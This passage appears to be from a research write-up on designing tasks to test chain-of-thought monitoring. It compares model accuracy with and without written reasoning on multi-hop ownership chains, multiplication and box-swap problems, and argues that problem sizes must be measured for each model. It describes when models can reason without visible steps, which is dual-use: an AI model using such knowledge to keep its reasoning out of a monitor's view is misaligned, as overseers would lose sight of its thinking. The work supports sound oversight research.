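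Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, chose the length of a chain of ownership facts in this way. They asked two questions about each chain and counted only cases in which the model got both right, so guessing would score 25%. At six hops, three models scored 95% to 100% with reasoning and 35% to 48% without it. After correcting for guessing, the models could still solve 13% to 31% of the cases without reasoning. Six hops is therefore a reasonable size, but a longer chain might have been better. Duzan and Stickland assumed, without checking, that six hops would also be enough for two further models.

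### Why each model needs its own measurement

Problem sizes that suit one model can be useless for the next. Without written steps, the 13 models tested by Baherwani and colleagues scored between 31.5% and 99.3% on four-digit multiplication. GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, so four-digit problems that were only somewhat too easy for testing the older model's written reasoning would reveal almost nothing about the newer model's. The setup also matters, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through an outside provider and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

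The upper end of the range of problem sizes also varies by model. Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B all fail at box problems with four swaps when they answer directly. With written steps, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B solve at least 98% of problems with 24 swaps, but Llama 3.1 8B solves only 42%.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) measured how much 11 models needed written steps by subtracting their accuracy when forced to answer at once from their accuracy with chain-of-thought. Most of the models needed written steps for multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Longer factors made little difference to direct accuracy, probably because the models had to give only the product's remainder after division by 4. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each factor, so extra digits add no necessary work, and 4657 × 3286 is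 no harder than 57 × 86.

A complexity proof can't replace these measurements because it doesn't give either end of the range of suitable problem sizes for a particular model. A good test also doesn't need a task outside TC0. For example, swaps of four boxes are in TC0 and work well for Qwen3-14B.

A proof can help a tester judge whether a type of problem will remain useful as models improve. Better training might let a model answer box-swap problems directly at any length its context allows, and the test would then stop working. For A5 products, if TC0 ≠ NC1, every fixed network has lengths it can't handle in one pass. The tester still has to find those lengths and check that the model can solve such problems in writing.
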